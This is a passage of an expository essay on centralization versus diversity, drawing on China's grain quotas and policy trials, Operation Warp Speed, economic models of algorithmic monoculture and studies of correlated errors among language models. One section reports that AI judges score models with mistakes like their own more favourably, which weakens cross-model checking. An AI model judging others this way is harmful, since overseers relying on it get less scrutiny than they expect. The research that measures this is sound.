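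After the famine the government kept its quota system but took only about 10% of production in 1965, compared with almost 30% in 1960. Production per person later fell by 5% to 10% several times without causing another famine. The lower quotas left slack that protected people, as the dormant seeds and slow-growing cells protect their populations, although the system remained as centralized as before.

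### Policy experiments that taught the wrong lessons

China's later governments often tried policies in a few places before adopting them nationally. This looks like a good compromise between central direction and variety. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 54% of them led to national policies. The rest usually stopped expanding without any announcement, so the trials spared the country some policies that would have failed.

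A trial predicts a policy's national effects well only if the test sites resemble the country as a whole. The national planning commission asked for representative sites, but in 80.7% of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. In about half of the experiments, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The bias was worse when the government had not already decided a policy's future and so most needed an unbiased test.

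Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to officials' incentives. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22% higher chance of promotion. Ministers favored places they knew. When a former provincial official became a minister, the ministry assigned 29% more experiments to that province. Ministries also avoided places with recent unrest, where a policy might have had its hardest test.

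Local leaders then worked to make the trials succeed. They spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and places that adopted the policy later did not match this spending. The central government did not account for such advantages. If a test county's income from land sales doubled during a trial for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. After national adoption, the average effect on local growth was 74% smaller than in the trials.

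Judging a reform only by the first places to try it can overstate its benefits. From 2003, some provinces began to manage the finances of certain counties directly, bypassing the level of government in between. The first counties to join were relatively rich, and their economies mostly benefited. Poorer counties joined later and did worse. Wang and Yang project that the reform would have had no net effect across the country, with gains in some counties offsetting losses in others. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it nationwide.

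These results suggest that a central optimizer can run many experiments and still learn mainly about favorable conditions. A policy chosen this way may be least reliable in poor or unstable places, and perhaps in a crisis, when every place is under strain. Wang and Yang did not test whether China would have done better without experiments.

Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, study what happened when China became more centralized. About 80% of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 came from local governments. After 2013, the share of local policies that came from above rose by about 30%, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Industrial policies imposed from above were 18% to 22% less suited to local industries and investment. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not cover their costs.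 Luo and colleagues estimate the lost output at ¥400 billion and the losses from centralization at more than four times its benefits.

Centralization had some benefits because local control had its own failures. Officials competing for promotion were reluctant to copy their rivals, and adoption of a policy fell by about 40% once the politician who had created it left. Some of China's local variety therefore came from officials passing over good policies because of who had created them. Comparing China before and after 2013 is useful because the country and the ruling party stayed the same, though other things also changed. The comparison mostly supports Hayek's argument, since the wind farms failed because they did not suit conditions that local people already knew about, not because of an unforeseen shock.

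### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed to obtain COVID-19 vaccines as fast as possible. It was centrally directed and in a great hurry, yet it preserved variety on purpose. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, his testimony to the Senate as one of the program's leaders, sets out the selection rule. Each candidate needed:

1. good evidence from laboratory or early human studies that it might be safe and effective;
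2. the ability to enter large trials quickly, while the virus was still spreading;
3. a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021;
4. one of four technologies that the program's scientists thought most likely to work.

The technologies were messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein; a carrier virus that cannot multiply; a weakened carrier virus that can multiply; and the viral protein itself, given with a substance that strengthens the immune response. The program aimed for two candidates of each kind, so that a problem with one technology would not stop the whole effort.

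Some invented odds show why this helps. Suppose each technology has a 60% chance of working against the virus, and each candidate based on a working technology has a 50% chance of success. Eight candidates would produce an average of 2.4 successful vaccines however the program spread them across technologies. If all eight used one technology, the chance of getting at least one vaccine would be just under 60%, because the technology itself might fail. With two candidates for each of four technologies, the chance would be about 91%, provided the technologies succeed or fail independently. Diversification would lower the average only if the planner had to include weaker technologies.

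The program ended up with six candidates. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that five had entered final-stage trials by the end of January 2021 and that regulators had authorized two, from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech. Both were about 95% effective, and both used messenger RNA. Nobody knew in May 2020 that backing only that technology would have been enough. The first two successes' shared method also suggests that vaccines based on one technology tend to succeed or fail together, which was the reason for backing several technologies.

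The hedge was expensive, as federal departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Institute for Progress' *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* describes this redundancy as a trade-off made for speed. Developing vaccines in parallel was faster than testing them one after another, so in this case variety did not slow the program down.

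Diversification helped production less. The program's goal was 300 million doses, but by January 31 companies had released only 63.7 million. GAO describes shortages of factories, trained workers and materials. Items that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks, and officials drew up a list of critical supplies that all six candidates needed. Although the vaccines worked in different ways, they shared much of their supply chain, as corn hybrids with different names had shared one cytoplasm.

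Central control also made the vaccines easier to compare, because the companies agreed to measure success in their trials by common standards, which they might not have done in a scattered effort. However, the candidates came from separate companies with different scientific approaches. The program could choose among several technologies because other people had spent years developing them, even when they looked unpromising. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a central optimizer could generate such variety by itself.

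### How far these cases can be trusted

Writers usually know how historical cases ended before they choose them. Scott looked for grand schemes that failed, and people remember Warp Speed because it worked. Few people write books about uniform policies that succeeded, such as removing lead from gasoline, or about hedged programs that wasted money. A fair test would list centrally directed policies before looking at their results and compare them with similar policies under local control. None of these studies does that, though Luo and colleagues come closest.

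Death tolls can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century happened in economies without markets. But most of those deaths came from a few episodes, chiefly in China and the Soviet Union, under dictatorships that punished people for reporting bad news. Famine can also occur without central planning, as it did in Ireland in the 1840s, where food was traded privately. China's later history suggests that central planning alone is not enough to cause a famine.

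Meng and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing provinces under one government. Their results are good evidence that fixed quotas killed people in China in those years, but they can't show whether an elected government with a free press would have kept the quotas once people began to starve.

### What better computation could fix

Computers could remove some of the faults in these cases. China's government often needed more than a year to establish the size of a harvest, but satellites and digital records can now provide estimates while the crop is still growing. A computer can recalculate the quotas in the worked example in seconds. Hayek's argument is also somewhat weaker today, because computers can store details about individual machines and shipments that his planners would have had to lump together, and machine learning can pick up some tacit skills from examples. A planner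 could also choose test sites at random, or at least correct for their wealth, which would remove much of the bias that Wang and Yang found.

Incentives are harder to fix. Local leaders in China hid grain to keep it for their villages and exaggerated harvests to win promotion. Meng and colleagues argue that fixed quotas appealed to the central government partly because they made lying less useful. Measuring fields more accurately would reduce this problem, but officials who know that a computer is judging their trial can still put extra money into it. The leaders who dismissed Peng's warning did so for political reasons, not because they lacked a calculation.

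More computing power doesn't determine what to measure. A forester with a modern computer and the same goal might have planted spruce more efficiently. He could have measured soil quality too, but he would have had no records of a second planting to learn from. Leaving a few stands as mixed forest would have given him a comparison, as well as seed and undamaged soil for replanting if the spruce did poorly.

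Better information can even reduce safety. In the years before the famine, China's government took a growing share of each harvest. Meng and colleagues suggest that this may have been because its estimates of what each region could produce were becoming more accurate, though exaggerated reports would have had the same effect. A planner who trusts the estimates has less reason to leave a margin, so forecasts that are accurate in ordinary years can leave people with less food in a year when the forecast is wrong.

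## Models of shared algorithms and central planners

In most of the cases so far, uniformity caused harm when something went wrong, such as a blight or a poor harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in ordinary conditions.

### Two firms and one algorithm

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

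In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they study, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by φ, so a higher φ means more accuracy. For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0, and φ is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a human evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
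|---|---|---|
| A human evaluator | 62.07 | 61.52 |
| The algorithm | 63.60 | 61.65 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 61.65 each, though each would get 62.07 if both kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

The loss comes from the second hire. Compared with two human evaluators, the algorithm's shared list raises the average value of the first hire from 71.43 to 73.30 but lowers that of the second from 52.72 to 50.00. The second firm has to take the runner-up on the same list, whereas an independent evaluator would judge everyone left afresh. For the same reason, a committee that wants to hire two people may do better to hire its favorite, then meet again the next day and rank the rest from scratch.

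The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, the first condition implies that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own human evaluator. As the algorithm's accuracy rises, the firm reaches a point where it is indifferent between joining its rival on the algorithm and being the only firm with a human evaluator. But by the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator does better still if its rival has one too, so two firms with the algorithm do worse than two firms with human evaluators. This remains true after a slight further rise in accuracy, which makes the algorithm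 strictly better for each firm.

This harm requires an algorithm that is only slightly better than people. In the worked example, it occurs only when the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers a human evaluator. Above it, the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion, so an AI system far more accurate than human evaluators would improve hiring even if every firm used it.

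The harm also tends to be small. It is 0.7% in the worked example and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. In another of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing a ranking has no effect under Plackett–Luce, a standard ranking model. In a case with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

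When the paradox occurs, variety raises the average quality of decisions, so keeping it requires no sacrifice in ordinary years and isn't a hedge in the biological sense. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the drop in quality when variety is lost could be hard to notice, since no sudden failure would draw attention to it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the firms' best possible total is at most twice what they get when each chooses its own ranking method. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the original model.) The result holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. It assumes that candidates' values are never negative and, roughly, that every ranking method is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

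The proof compares the firms' actual hires with their hires in the best arrangement. Some of the people hired in the best arrangement may, in the actual one, already have been hired by an earlier firm. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the actual total includes them and is therefore at least half of the best. Otherwise, the people still available when their firm's turn comes account for more than half. Each of those firms could switch to the method it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, do at least as well as if it hired that available person. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

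A guarantee of half is not very comforting for an economy, although typical losses are probably much smaller. The accuracy condition is a more serious limit, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that losses can be arbitrarily large if rankings can violate it freely. An unforeseen shock could easily cause such violations by making a once-reliable algorithm rank bad loans above good ones. Their theorem is therefore reassuring about ordinary conditions, but not about the rare events that the bet-hedging argument is about.

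### Does a shared algorithm shut more people out?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, warn that if many employers or lenders use the same system, or systems built from the same parts, they may all reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs, so the same number of people end up without work either way. They argue that someone the first firm rejects may well be the next firm's best remaining candidate.

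Suppose two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share one ranking, C is left out in two of the six possible rankings, the two that put C last. If the firms rank separately, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is left out in the 12 pairs where the first firm ranks someone else top and the second firm ranks the other remaining candidate above C. C's chance of being left out is therefore one third in both cases.

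When firms use different algorithms, a person can be second on every list and still get nothing, if each firm has a different favorite. Whether monoculture is worse for a particular group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each one puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm never shuts out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when every result comes from one ranking.

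They also consider whether monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B misses out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B misses out again. A shared ranking that changed who came last would give B a job in at least one of the two years. They grant that outcomes under polyculture also vary with the order in which firms hire, but they see no general reason to expect polyculture to spread jobs more evenly over time.

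A related worry is that monoculture changes how people can improve their chances. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game, while several algorithms let people improve their prospects by sending more applications, which favors those with time and money. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these effects count both for and against monoculture.

Their reply about exclusion assumes a fixed number of winners, so it is convincing for jobs and college places, and roughly so for loans, where lenders have a set amount to lend. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. In medicine, the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed. If one hospital's model misses a disease, a different model elsewhere may catch it without making anyone else's diagnosis wrong.

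*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether developers who have only one dataset can avoid this kind of shared failure by training several models that rarely fail together. If three independent models each misjudge a person with a probability of 10%, all three do so only 0.1% of the time, while three copies of one model all do so 10% of the time. Rerunning the training makes new random choices, so it can keep models from sharing errors that come from those choices, but not errors that come from a gap in the data. If a kind of patient makes up one in a thousand people, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and then no number of models trained on that sample would have any evidence about such patients. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. But no amount of past data would include an event that has never happened,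 so training several models on the same history may give little protection against a new kind of shock.

### Pooling many judgments in one system

Hedden and Raghavan take the informational case against monoculture more seriously. Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three are identical, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem generalizes the first result. As the number of independent, better-than-chance judges grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%.

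Independence is a strong assumption for both people and algorithms. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. If the three judges copied one another on half of all questions, their majority would be right 74.2% of the time. The benefit of using several AI models therefore depends on how similar their errors are, which researchers can measure.

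Hedden and Raghavan also describe a model with many firms, in which a candidate gets an offer if her highest score across the firms clears a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best candidates, even though every firm's judgment is poor. This happens only if very large errors are rare enough. If they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes random.

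Their main reply is that one system can combine several models. An ensemble that takes the majority view of three independent models is right 78.4% of the time, and if every firm uses it, that is still a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating the hiring of 1,000 candidates. In ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one noisy estimate of each candidate's value. In polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and in the ensemble, all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. The ensemble's hires were the best on average, polyculture's were close behind, and ordinary monoculture's were somewhat worse. The ensemble uses all the estimates in every decision, while a firm in polyculture uses only its own.

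This is a strong argument about average quality, but it doesn't settle the question of resilience. Suppose three hospitals face the same yes-or-no question about a new disease.

| Arrangement | Average share of hospitals that are right | Chance that all three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own independent judge | 70% | 2.7% |
| All share one judge | 70% | 30% |
| All share an ensemble of three judges | 78.4% | 21.6% |

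The ensemble makes fewer mistakes, but every hospital makes the same ones. If only the total of patients' outcomes matters, the ensemble is the best choice. If society needs at least one hospital to find the right treatment so that others can copy it, separate judges are much safer. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a central system could imitate polyculture exactly by giving each hospital a different judge's opinion. But whoever ran the system would have to want that and accept lower accuracy in ordinary cases.

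They also doubt that ensembles are always feasible. Pooling every hiring manager's views would mean asking all of them, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. One firm may give personality tests while another reads candidates' social media, and a central designer may decide that neither adds enough to justify the effort. They expect competition to help, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But this rewards information that is useful now, and a firm would earn much less from a method whose only advantage would appear in a crisis that may be decades away.

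### Learning which option is best

Hedden and Raghavan consider lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. They analyze it as a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard model in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs and see the result only for the option they chose. For example, doctors might choose between two treatments, each of which cures an unknown share of patients, by picking the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment happens to fail for its first few patients, doctors may stop using it and never learn that it is better.

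In monoculture every doctor sees all previous results. In polyculture the doctors belong to separate groups that see only their own results, apart from a small initial sample that everyone shares. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society wrong about which treatment is better. This is because separate groups are unlikely to all be misled by chance. If each of five groups independently had a 20% chance of abandoning the better treatment, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time. But patients in an unlucky group keep getting the worse treatment even though another group has the evidence against it.

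Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture lost less value over time than ordinary monoculture and produced more accurate knowledge of who the best candidates were. An ensemble that began with everyone's information lost even less value, and its knowledge of the best candidates was about as accurate as polyculture's.

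A shared algorithm can also explore on purpose. The upper confidence bound algorithm, for example, ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their value, which favors those with the least data. Hedden and Raghavan worry that users would resist such a system, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform later customers. Yet Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show some lower-ranked results to learn from them, and users have not left in large enough numbers to stop it. A population with varied enough tastes, or one in which some people ignore recommendations, also explores without anyone planning it. If AI made people's choices more uniform or persuaded more people to follow its advice, it would reduce this unplanned exploration.

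### Prices and the optimal plan

A planner who pooled all the information in an economy would be running the largest possible ensemble. Hayek thought no one could collect that much knowledge, but the mathematics of planning shows that central calculation and decentralized action can be combined. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who developed what is now called linear programming, found that the best plan comes with a set of prices that local managers can use to carry it out.

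Suppose a country has 100 tons of steel and 80 weeks of labor, and can make three products.

| Product | Steel needed | Labor needed | Value to consumers | Cost of inputs at shadow prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plow | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cart | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Pump | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 |

The plan with the highest total value is 40 plows, 20 carts and no pumps, which uses up all the steel and labor and is worth 280. Solving the problem also yields a shadow price for each resource, the amount one more unit would add to the total. The shadow price is 2 for a ton of steel and 1 for a week of labor. At these prices plows and carts break even, and pumps lose 0.5 each. The resources are worth 100 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 280, the same as the output. A manager who knows only the two prices and his own methods can therefore tell that he should not make pumps.

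McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, derives the general result for an economy that machines run without human labor. Production rates are optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve them, if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. McAllester stresses that this result describes one moment in an economy with linear production, whereas a real economy would have to keep adjusting as technology changed. Managers also can't work out from the prices how much to make, because a process that breaks even does so at any scale.

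In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) said that such a complex economy cannot be centralized "up to the last nail", and that planners need prices that make it profitable for local managers to do what benefits the whole system. He also acknowledged that the necessary data often contained large errors or did not exist, that managers needed a personal interest in reporting truthfully, and that existing methods could not properly value new technology.

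*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) adds a computational objection to central planning. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products, and a plan has to specify where each one goes. Even if a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, it would need about a thousand years to handle 1,000 locations, because the work grows much faster than the number of variables. One second was a generous assumption, since desktop software in 2012 needed a few minutes for a problem of that size. Calculating only the prices is no easier than calculating the whole plan. The thousand-year estimate assumes the problem has no special structure to exploit, and faster computers and better methods could reduce it greatly, but the essay's other objections would remain. Someone still has to decide how much each product is worth, and people may lie to the planners.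 Many activities also have fixed costs, such as the crew and fuel a flight needs however few passengers it carries, and these mean that prices no longer correspond neatly to the best plan.

The pumps are the most important part of the example for the argument about AI because the best plan makes none, even though they are only slightly worse than the alternatives. In general, a linear plan never needs more active processes than it has scarce resources, so it can discard many methods that are nearly as good as those it keeps. Decentralizing the plan through prices doesn't change this, because managers who follow the prices drop the pumps too. Similarly, American seed companies all abandoned hand detasseling because each saved money by doing so. If a flood would make pumps vital, protecting a pump factory depends on accounting for that possibility, whether one planner or many managers do it.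 A planner could include the flood in the calculation, and managers would then profit at the resulting prices from keeping the factory ready.

### A simulated contest between planner and market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compared a computer planner with two market models in simulated economies of 150 sectors. It scored each system by a loss that combined eleven harms, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better market model, which had extra hedging and smoother prices, and 0.31 for the plain one. The planner had the lowest loss in every economy, and searches for shocks that would change this found none.

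Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence for planning and lists design choices that favored the planner:

- In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them.
- Only the planner used the matrix of which sectors supply which others.
- The code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.
- The planner had a rule to protect essential goods, one of the things the score measured, and the markets had no equivalent.
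- Most of the economies reserved for the final test were of the same types as the earlier ones.

Randomly assigning 140 firms to sectors should leave about 59 sectors empty, so running more simulations would only repeat the bias. The model also treats innovation as a penalty that varies with the shocks, and neither planners nor firms can discover anything. It therefore can't show whether a planner would find new products or methods as well as a market does, which is the main question about exploration.

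### Exploration inside a central optimizer

If better technology solved the problems of data, incentives and computing, it would still be unclear whether a central optimizer could explore enough on its own or would need people and organizations it doesn't control.

There are several reasons to think a central optimizer could maintain diversity within itself. Evolution's variation comes largely from random mutation, which a computer can easily imitate. Large companies are usually bad at nurturing start-ups, but much of the trouble comes from incentives, since managers protect the existing business and founders want to own what they build. A central optimizer whose parts truly shared its goals might avoid such conflicts. It could also pursue many lines of research in parallel without repeating forgotten failures. AlphaStar, an AI system that learned to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*,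 is a small example. Its designers trained a league of competing agents with different strategies inside one program because a single agent could get stuck in a narrow style of play.

It would be harder for a central optimizer to imitate entrepreneurs and scientists than to imitate mutation. Entrepreneurs and scientists may spend years on an idea that looks bad to everyone else, and most who do so turn out to be wrong. To imitate them, the optimizer would have to keep funding work that it expected to fail.

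The most serious difficulty is that a person or program has to judge the results. If one evaluator decides which experiments to start, continue and adopt, its blind spots affect all the experiments, however varied they are. China's policy trials had a similar weakness, because the central government judged them all and overlooked the extra effort behind their results.

A central optimizer could lose fewer good ideas by using several evaluators whose errors are independent. Suppose each evaluator misses 30% of good ideas and approves 30% of bad ones. If approval from any one of three evaluators were enough, the system would lose only 2.7% of good ideas, but it would fund 66% of bad ones instead of the 30% a single evaluator would approve. An optimizer that judged itself by its success rate would therefore have an incentive to remove the two extra evaluators. To keep them, it would have to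 give them budgets and standards that it could not easily override, which would make it more like a decentralized system.

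## Experiments on how alike AI models are

A hospital group or bank that worries about one AI model's blind spots can use models from several companies, but this protects it only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have used exam questions, resumes, guessing games, simulated markets and creative writing to test how much models differ.

### How often models share a mistake

Some public leaderboards publish every answer that AI models give to standard questions, along with the models' scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used these answers to compare models in pairs. For each pair, it took the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. It left out questions that either model got right so that two good models would not look alike just because both are usually right.

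| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (open models) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (many commercial models) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column shows how often models would agree if they picked at random among the wrong answers. Nearly every pair agreed more often than that. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

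They then used regression to find which pairs agree most. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two from the same company about 62%. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises by 13 or 14 points. Changing provider therefore does little to restore independence, especially among the best models. Origins matter more on Hugging Face, where coming from the same company adds about 7 points and sharing a basic architecture adds about 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5. But even there, models of average accuracy with neither in common agree about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate.

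Shared mistakes are dangerous partly because people treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and a user accepts any answer that both give. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among three wrong answers, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, that share rises to 3.6%. If they also tend to err on the same questions, so that both are wrong 12% of the time instead of 4%, it rises to 9%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organizations to treat unanimous agreement among AI agents in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign, and to add other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules.

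### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different measure. They compare how often two models agree, A, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, E:

similarity = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of questions with four options. If each is right half the time, E is 33% and their similarity is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, E is 81% and their similarity is only 0.46, because two accurate models would agree on most questions anyway. (The full measure also takes into account how confident each model is in each option.)

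Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

This is a problem when one AI system checks another. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A company that uses a second model to catch the first one's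 errors may therefore get less scrutiny than it expects.

Greater similarity doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures, though, because capable models make fewer mistakes. Two independent models with 60% accuracy are both wrong 16% of the time, while two models with 95% accuracy are both wrong only 5% of the time, even if they make exactly the same mistakes. In ordinary conditions people would be better off with the second pair. But if an unfamiliar event made accuracy collapse, identical models would fail together. Exam questions with known answers are a poor test of how models would handle such events. Both studies also used models released by early 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in today's much stronger models.

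Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and variety in simulated hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions, then let simulated firms hire using the ratings. Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and the best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These recent models were more alike than models picked at random from all 20, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

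The same data show how much variety comes from using several models. Suppose 20 firms are filling the same kind of job and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If they use 20 different models, about 20% get none. If the models' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% would get none. Unrelated rankings aren't the ideal, though, because some applicants may suit none of the jobs, and competent firms would all reject them.

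*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and also found mixed results. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Rewording the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

### Choosing a baseline

All these results depend on how much agreement one should expect between unrelated models. Such models can succeed and fail together simply because some questions are easier than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and every model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, while the other half are hard, with a 45% chance. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. If all questions were equally hard, two independent models would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them. In this test they would do so on 70.5%, even though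 neither influences the other and they share no special weakness.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboard data with this in mind. Two of the three had helped to start this line of research: Nikhil Garg is also an author of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the original model of two firms sharing an algorithm. They borrowed a formula from the design of school tests:

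chance of being right = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how much ability helps with it, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that converts the total into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer counts as hard to reject. Once the baseline included difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of models that had looked strongly alike now looked slightly less alike than the baseline predicted.

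This could mean that the models were never very alike, but a second experiment suggests another explanation. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them used the same method, random forests. These 40 appeared unrelated when the researchers analyzed them alone, but their similarity became visible once other kinds of models were added. The formula has to estimate how hard each item is from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample shares a weakness, the items affected by it just look hard. The researchers saw the same pattern when they began with only OpenAI's models on Helm and gradually added other companies' models.

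Jo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right for Helm. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of models look independent, so no calculation can identify the right explanation without a judgment about what to count as difficulty. Goel and colleagues dismissed difficulty as an explanation because their measure rose only slightly on harder questions, but that doesn't show how much agreement a mixture of easy and hard questions would produce by itself.

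Three models may misdiagnose the same patient because they share a blind spot or because the case is hard for all of them. The patient is no better off either way, but the remedy differs. A different kind of model might catch an error that comes from a shared blind spot. If the case is hard for every available system, buying another model won't help, and the hospital needs better tests or a human specialist.

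When AI models all give the same answer and it is marked wrong, they may share an error or the answer key may be mistaken, and their answers alone don't reveal which. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in the study had apparently failed. On one question every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

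### Similarity by default and by choice

People often have reasons to match others or to differ from them. Drivers, for example, want to use the same side of the road but different routes. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether AI models can do both. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different answer. Comparing the groups separates the similarity that participants show by default from the similarity they choose for a reward. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

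| Partners | No reason to match or differ | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models were much more alike than people by default, and even pairs of different models matched more than twice as often as pairs of people. They also responded to the reward in the right direction, since the number 1 was only their fourth most common choice when matching didn't matter, but they chose it 79% of the time when matching was rewarded. Two models that agree by default may therefore choose differently when their users benefit from different choices, so measuring default similarity can overstate the problem.

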